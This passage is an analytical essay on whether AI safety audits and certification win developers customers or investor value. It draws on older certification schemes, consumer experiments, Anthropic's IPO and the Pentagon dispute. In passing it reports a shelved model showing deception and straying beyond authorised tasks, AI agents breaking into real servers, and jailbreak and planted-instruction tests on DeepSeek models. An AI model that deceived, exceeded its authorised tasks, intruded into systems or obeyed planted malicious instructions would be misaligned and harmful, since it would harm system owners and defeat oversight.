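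In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

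Supporters of audits might blame the lack of outside checks. The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test that explanation. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

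### What separated the better schemes

| Scheme | What it checked | Who checked | Could buyers see who did badly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Privacy policies and practices | Mostly the site itself | No | Certified sites were worse than others |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Privacy rules and complaint record | The certifier, in detail | No | Certified sites were average or slightly better |
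| Los Angeles grades | Conditions in the kitchen | County inspectors | Yes, usually from the street | An A raised revenue; the effect on illness is disputed |
| ISO 9001 | Quality procedures | Private certifiers | No | Adopters survived and grew more |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Management practices | The company itself | No | Members improved no faster |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management practices | Outside certifiers | No | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |

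Independent checking helps, but the later years of Responsible Care suggest that it is not enough if the checker looks only at procedures, since a plant with a flawless pollution programme can still pollute. The Los Angeles inspectors, by contrast, checked the kitchens themselves.

The grades also exposed bad restaurants, because where Los Angeles required the cards, a restaurant with a C had to put it in the window. But under a voluntary scheme, a company that fails looks the same to buyers as one that never applied, so a company that applies risks only the fee.

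Buyers also had different reasons to care. A diner who picks a clean restaurant protects their own health, and a manufacturer that buys from an ISO 9001 supplier hopes to get fewer faulty parts. But the people who breathe a chemical plant's emissions are mostly its neighbours, and few of them buy its products. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI are more like those emissions, because much of the harm would fall on people who aren't buyers. However, these schemes differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each feature mattered.

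Illinois's compulsory audits will share a weakness with Responsible Care, because auditors will check each developer against a framework it wrote itself. But like the grade cards, the published reports should let customers see which developers did badly.

### Labels on AI products

Researchers have begun to test whether labels affect how people view AI, and the results conflict. Scharowski and colleagues' *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), an early study, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people. Labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than doubts about how well a model performed.

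In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found almost no such benefit. They asked 520 people to imagine letting an online adviser invest inherited money for them. One group learned nothing about the AI adviser's quality. A second read that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their investment preferences. A fourth group got a certified human adviser. The certificate and the proof had practically no effect on trust or on how much people invested. The median investment was higher with the proof, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but the difference could have been due to chance.

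Telling participants that the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust much more. This makes sense for a product that people use often, because they soon see whether it works. The result is less reassuring for rare disasters, which customers can't learn about from ordinary use. A certificate would be most useful for those risks, but a model that has never caused a disaster may seem trustworthy even if it isn't certified.

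Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others that found no effect from AI certification labels. One possible explanation is that labels help only when people start out with low trust in a product. If so, labels might do little for frontier developers, whose products more than a billion people already use, and more for a new company with an unfamiliar name.

People may also care who issues the label. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body producing AI labels. Frontier AI has no such body, and a customer would have to know the difference between METR, a state-designated verification organisation and a company selling certificates.

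### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Asking people whether safety matters to them is a poor way to find out how much they would pay for it. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said that certification or a similar designation was very important when choosing a financial adviser. But in Tausch and colleagues' own experiment, a certificate made hardly any difference.

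Choice experiments are better because they force people to give something up. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), each participant made eight choices, each between two AI hiring systems. The systems differed, for example, in whether a human made the decision, whether applicants got an explanation, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Researchers can use many such choices to work out how much higher an error rate people would accept in return for an explanation. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the same method to compare ethical principles, arguing that it gives more reliable answers than other surveys of what people say they prefer.

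If price is one of the features, the method can also put a monetary value on safety:

value of a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of a $1 price cut on choice

For example, if an audit increases people's likelihood of choosing an assistant as much as a $2 cut in its monthly price would, the audit is worth $2 a month to them. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert ran an experiment of this kind on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. The result in the title fits the pattern in older industries, since an explanation helps the user while lower energy use mostly benefits other people.

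Trust may also bring in more customers without raising the price each one will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to do various jobs. Median answers ranged from $2 a month for mental health support to $8.99 for help at work. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something. For monthly payments, the odds were 1.52 times as high with each extra unit of trust, so if half the people at one level of trust would pay, about 60% of those one unit higher would. But among people willing to pay, those with more trust did not offer significantly more. The survey compared different people, so it can't show that an audit would create the extra trust.

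Nobody had to spend any money when giving these answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a simple method to get honest bids for AI assistants with real money. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what the assistant cost to provide bought it at that cost, and everyone else got nothing. Someone who values the subscription at £4 has no reason to bid anything else, because they would miss out at a cost of £3 if they bid £2, and might have to pay £5 if they bid £6.

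*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a similar auction to measure confidence in an AI tool. Participants bid part of a fixed allowance for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. Someone who bids 25 cents presumably expects at least an even chance of succeeding. Neither experiment measured how much people would pay for a safety certificate, but researchers could easily do so by offering one group an assistant with an audit report and another group the same assistant without it.

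Experiments with real purchases in other markets suggest that customers would pay little extra for certified safety. In Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch's *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2012), people could buy a DVD from either of two online shops, one of which required more sensitive personal data. Almost all buyers chose that shop when it was €1 cheaper, and the two shops sold about the same number of DVDs when their prices were equal.

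*The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) found more encouraging results. When search results showed a clear privacy rating next to each shop, participants paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to buy from a shop with better privacy. Like the cards in Los Angeles, the ratings were easy to compare at the moment of choice. A 100-page risk report on a developer's website is hard to compare with others, and customers don't see it when they are choosing.

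Participants in most of these studies were members of the public who spent little or no money. A bank that buys AI for 50,000 employees can pay specialists to read an audit report, and has far more to lose from a bad choice. Experiments on individuals are therefore weak evidence of what such customers would pay.

### What ISO 42001 certifies

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001. It requires a company to have a management system for AI, with a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. An outside certifier checks the system, usually returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

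ISO 42001 doesn't set a maximum rate of deception or a limit on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. A company could meet the standard and still release a misaligned model if it followed its process for assessing and handling the risk. AIUC-1, by contrast, requires outsiders to test the product every quarter. An ISO 42001 certificate can show a customer that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and keeps records, which is useful to know about a small supplier. It adds little to what customers can already learn about a frontier developer that publishes a detailed safety framework.

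Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification. Its sales have grown enormously since, but its models have also become far more capable, so it is unclear how much the certificate contributed. As of early December 2026, no independent study appears to have linked ISO 42001 to higher sales. Researchers could test for a link with Levine and Toffel's method, by matching certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones and comparing their revenue over time. The results for ISO 9001 make a commercial benefit plausible, but such a benefit would not show whether the certified companies' models were safer.

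### Surveys from companies that sell governance

Much of the published evidence that responsible AI pays comes from consultancies and software vendors. *Emerging AI Governance is an Opportunity for Business Leaders to Accelerate Innovation* (Gupta, Uuk and colleagues, 2023) has four authors, two of whom worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It cites BCG's finding that AI systems' failure rate "was reduced by 9%" in companies that put responsible AI in place before expanding their use of AI.

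That number is weak evidence. If half of all AI projects fail, a 9% reduction could mean a fall to 45.5% or, if it means percentage points, to 41%. Companies that set up a governance programme early may also have better engineers, bigger budgets or more patient managers, any of which could prevent failures. The figure also concerns failed projects, so it does not show that customers paid more.

Gupta and colleagues also point to commercial aviation, where an American safety programme preceded an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008, while passenger traffic grew by about 5% a year. Safer flying may well have encouraged people to fly, but traffic also depends on incomes and fares. The programme also shared accident data across the industry instead of giving any one airline a certificate to advertise.

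A consultancy that sells governance advice has little reason to publish a survey showing that the advice made no difference, so readers are likely to see mainly favourable results. Respondents are also often managers who chose the programme and are reluctant to say it wasted money.

Sellers of certificates could produce much stronger evidence cheaply. Edelman pointed out that a website can show its seal to a random selection of visitors and compare their sign-up rate with that of the other visitors. To detect a rise in the sign-up rate from 5% to 5.5%, a company would need about 30,000 visitors with the seal and 30,000 without, which a popular chatbot could get in minutes. In its marketing, TRUSTe instead quoted a customer, Realty Tracker, which said the seal had built confidence and increased registrations.

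## How customers and investors have treated AI safety in practice

No frontier developer appears to have published results from the cheap experiment that Edelman suggested. The evidence on whether safety earns developers a premium comes from sources that are harder to interpret, such as sales, cancelled contracts and share prices.

Supporters of the premium argument usually cite Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with AI safety as its stated mission. In November 2026, the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $94 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

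### Why Anthropic's growth proves little

Anthropic has said its sales were running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they were $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company was already known for safety when its sales were small, but between those dates its models improved greatly and businesses everywhere began buying AI. It also launched Claude Code, a programming assistant that the website Lightsource describes as one of Anthropic's fastest-growing products, with billions of dollars in annualised revenue.

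Supporters can reply that a good reputation may matter only once a model is good enough to buy. A bank choosing between two equally capable models could well pick the one from the more careful company, but total sales can't show how often this happens.

The most quoted market-share figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI received 27%. Menlo gains if Anthropic looks successful, so these figures need independent confirmation. Even if they are right, they suggest that coding explains Anthropic's share better than safety does, since Menlo put its share of the coding market at 54%.

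Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz blames the models, saying that people disliked three versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems over data retention with Claude Fable. If he is right, customers responded quickly to a change in quality. However, the public learned that summer that Claude models had broken into real systems, so safety concerns may also have contributed to the slowdown.

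A real safety premium might not show up in such figures. For a company with sales of $16.8 billion a quarter, a 0.1% increase would bring in $67 million a year. That would pay for several audits at the second assurance level, even after the cost of serving the extra customers, but nobody could detect it in the sales of a company growing by 45% in three months.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence, because it began suddenly and was not caused by a change in Claude's capabilities. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February, it refused to drop these restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's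 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk and gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. OpenAI took over a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

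The designation also affected other customers, because defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work, Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth went further and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the ban covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). A cautious contractor might have dropped Claude altogether while waiting to find out who was right.

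Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises:

| Business affected | Executives' account |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue |
| A Food and Drug Administration project | A partner switched to a rival model, ending hopes of more than $100 million in sales |
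| Talks with financial institutions | Disruption to deals worth about $180 million |
| One financial technology customer | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million |
| All customers, in 2026 | Possible loss of several billion dollars |

The executives were trying to persuade a judge that Anthropic needed urgent help, so they had reason to describe the damage as severe. The individual contracts are more convincing than the forecast of billions, which depended on how many customers would read the ban as broadly as Hegseth did.

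Anthropic's finance chief also warned that the dispute would make raising money more expensive. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and at $965 billion in May. Anthropic might have raised money on better terms without the dispute, but it did not run short of investors.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that officials had retaliated against it for its speech. She wrote that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic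 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning complicates the premium argument. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that this could make Claude unreliable in a military operation. ABC News reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforces its own limits. Other customers may see a reason to buy Claude in the same restrictions that the Pentagon regarded as a defect.

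### Whether consumers rewarded Anthropic

Some consumers rewarded Anthropic, at least for a few days. The app analytics company Sensor Tower tracked the response in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60% over the same period. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

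Nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the previous day. Over the four days to 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times the previous month's level.

These percentages overstate the shift. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but Lee says they were down only 2% from the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend decline.

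Claude had also climbed close to 100 places in the App Store rankings in the month before the dispute. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier. The dispute still seems to have had its own effect, since downloads and deletions jumped on the days of the announcements.

Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, so they do not measure how many of the new users stayed. At the time, Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. To replace $150 million a year in lost Pentagon revenue, Anthropic would have needed about 625,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year, before app store fees. If it had lost $2 billion, it would have needed more than 8 million.

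The episode is also weak evidence of how much customers value audits. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what customers could do with Claude and had nothing to do with its ISO 42001 certificate or outside reviews of its governance. People who switched may have opposed military AI, disliked the president or wanted to punish OpenAI. They were rewarding a public stand that, unlike an audit report, anyone could understand from a headline.

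### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. On the cover, the company tells investors that it has a duty to balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The risk section, about 90 of the roughly 300 pages, has more information on what safety might cost.

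*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes several passages about competition. Anthropic says it has advocated regulations that could limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Such rules could also affect when it releases new models. The company adds that regulators have already used its disclosures as a reason to scrutinise it more closely than "less transparent competitors". This is direct evidence against the idea that openness is always good for business, though Anthropic does not say how much the extra scrutiny cost.

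Anthropic also expects its views on safety to make it a political target, with possible consequences including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still plans to keep speaking out. Nolan reported that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about danger "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

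The length of the list is weak evidence, since a prospectus is written partly to protect the company legally. A promise to investors that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety would be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to bear such costs. On his reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its progress only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI.

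That is a rational position for a company that fears losing customers during a pause. It also suggests that Anthropic's managers do not expect a safety premium large enough to make up for falling behind.

### Models that developers could not sell

An audit costs a frontier developer far less than a delayed release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

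OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It has not published what the delay cost. If GPT-6.1 would have brought in an extra $300 million of profit a month, a six-week delay would have cost about $450 million, enough to pay for roughly 450 audits at $1 million each. Customers may have kept using the previous Astra model, in which case OpenAI lost much less.

The decision counts in favour of OpenAI's governance, because the company acted on a bad test result it could have ignored. It does not show that customers rewarded the delay. When GPT-6.2 came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI may also have been trying to avoid a repeat of July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Avoiding another such incident can be good business, but it prevents a loss rather than allowing the company to charge more.

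Anthropic lost sales for a different reason. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found they could get Claude Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing their questions, and had taken this to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells rival models.

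Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic's sales averaged about $127 million a day that quarter. If the order reduced them by a tenth, the company would have lost about $240 million in sales over the 19 days. Supporters of audits can fairly cite that as a strong reason to find weaknesses before somebody else does. But Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework and outside reviewers, and these did not protect it from the order.

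OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes such arrangements as a licensing system in practice. If officials keep deciding which models may go on sale, a developer could profit from good testing by getting its models to market sooner, even if no customer pays extra for the testing.

Robotaxis show how costly it can be to lose permission to operate. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting its cars' safety. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. Because robotaxis need permits and the injuries they cause are visible, regulators could punish this failure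 much more easily than they could punish a hidden flaw in a chatbot.

### Cheap Chinese models

Many American companies have chosen models that cost less and give them more control. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, published on 20 November, found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Buyers like these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to restrict the models, so they had a reason to stress how widely companies use them.

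Published safety results have not kept companies away from Chinese models, though buyers could have known about some of the dangers. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Newer Chinese models may do better, and the centre belongs to a government that wants American models to win.

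Their choice is not necessarily careless. A retailer that uses a model to sort product reviews faces little risk from the model's knowledge of weapons. It may also get better data protection, because it can run the model on its own computers without sending anything to a developer.

### What buyers require

Procurement rules can also create a premium, since a supplier without the right certificate cannot bid. Cloud companies already generally need an independent security assessment, under a programme called FedRAMP, before American agencies will use them. The Pentagon began phasing in compulsory cybersecurity certification for its suppliers in November 2025, and many of them will need an outside assessor. Private companies also often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls over matters such as data security.

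As of early December 2026, no major procurement rule appears to require an audit of a frontier model's alignment. White House budget office guidance from December 2025 tells agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its limits, but does not tell them to ask for an outside audit. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would exclude models by origin instead of by test results. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy discouraged safeguards by penalising a supplier for keeping its own.

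The existing requirements mostly protect the buyer. This helps distinguish a premium for safety from premiums for other things that companies sell under the name of trust:

| What the buyer may be paying for | Who mainly benefits | Evidence from AI buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The customer | Anthropic's growth slowed when users reportedly disliked its new models |
| Data protection | The customer and people whose data it holds | Security audits are a condition of many contracts |
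| Brand and values | The customer, who feels better about the purchase | Claude's downloads doubled in two days during the Pentagon dispute |
| Protection from catastrophes | Mostly people who are not customers | Nobody has measured a premium |

A developer may have to trade one of these benefits for another. It may need to store and examine conversations to catch people who misuse a model, which some customers will see as weaker data protection. A strict filter can prevent an attack but also refuse a security engineer's legitimate request.

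Reliability and alignment overlap more as AI agents gain access to customers' systems. If an agent deletes files or attacks a stranger to finish its task, the company using it may be the first to suffer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats such failures as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, slow sales and erode business customers' trust. This is probably the best reason to expect a larger safety premium in future, but it applies only to misbehaviour that customers can see.

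### Whether investors price governance

Economists often measure how investors react to news with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compare that with what happened on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the return moves with the market. If a developer's shares would normally have risen by 1% but fell by 3%, the abnormal return is −4%.

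Researchers usually estimate α and β from 100 or more trading days. Anthropic's shares had traded for 11 days by 4 December. They fell below the offer price within a week and then rose to about 45% above it, as *Fortune* reported in two articles that month. If such shares typically move by 5% a day, an announcement would have to move them by about 10% to stand out from ordinary movements. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $200 billion, far more than anyone expects an audit to be worth. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so there was no market price to react when it shelved GPT-6.1.

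Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% in one day in February 2023, after a promotional video showed its Bard chatbot making a factual error about a telescope. A year later, they fell by more than 4% in a day after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In both cases, investors seem to have worried about the quality of Google's products and its ability to compete. Two falls are too few to establish a pattern, and the first may also have reflected Microsoft's announcement of its own AI search engine the day before.

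Research on cyberattacks fits the same pattern. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that a company's shares lost about 1% on average when attackers stole personal financial information, but found no significant fall after other attacks. Investors may therefore respond to a safety failure mainly when it drives away customers or leads to lawsuits.

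Private investors have also backed developers with poor safety records. In January 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, while authorities in several countries were responding to sexualised images of real people that its Grok chatbot had produced. The scandal did not stop the deal, but some of the investors had probably committed their money before it began, so the deal does not prove that they were indifferent to it.

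Anthropic's valuation kept rising while its safety ratings fell and it weakened its commitments. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Neither these events nor Anthropic's growth proves whether investors value safety in general, but the events make it hard to argue that investors were paying for the particular commitments Anthropic gave up.

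Investors do examine governance, but they often use the word to mean who controls a company. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and said it could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. The open questions were about legal structure, the founders' control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. From the answers, shareholders could learn who can overrule whom, but not whether Anthropic's tests can detect a misaligned model.

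According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can elect a majority of the directors, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to value it less. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* warned that analysts might call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a better chatbot. Investors bought the shares anyway, so a formal duty to the public evidently does not prevent a company from raising a lot of money.

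Nobody knows whether that duty raised or lowered the price, because investors couldn't buy shares in an otherwise identical Anthropic without it. If they paid even 1% more because of the company's reputation for safety, that premium made up more than $900 million of what they paid in November.
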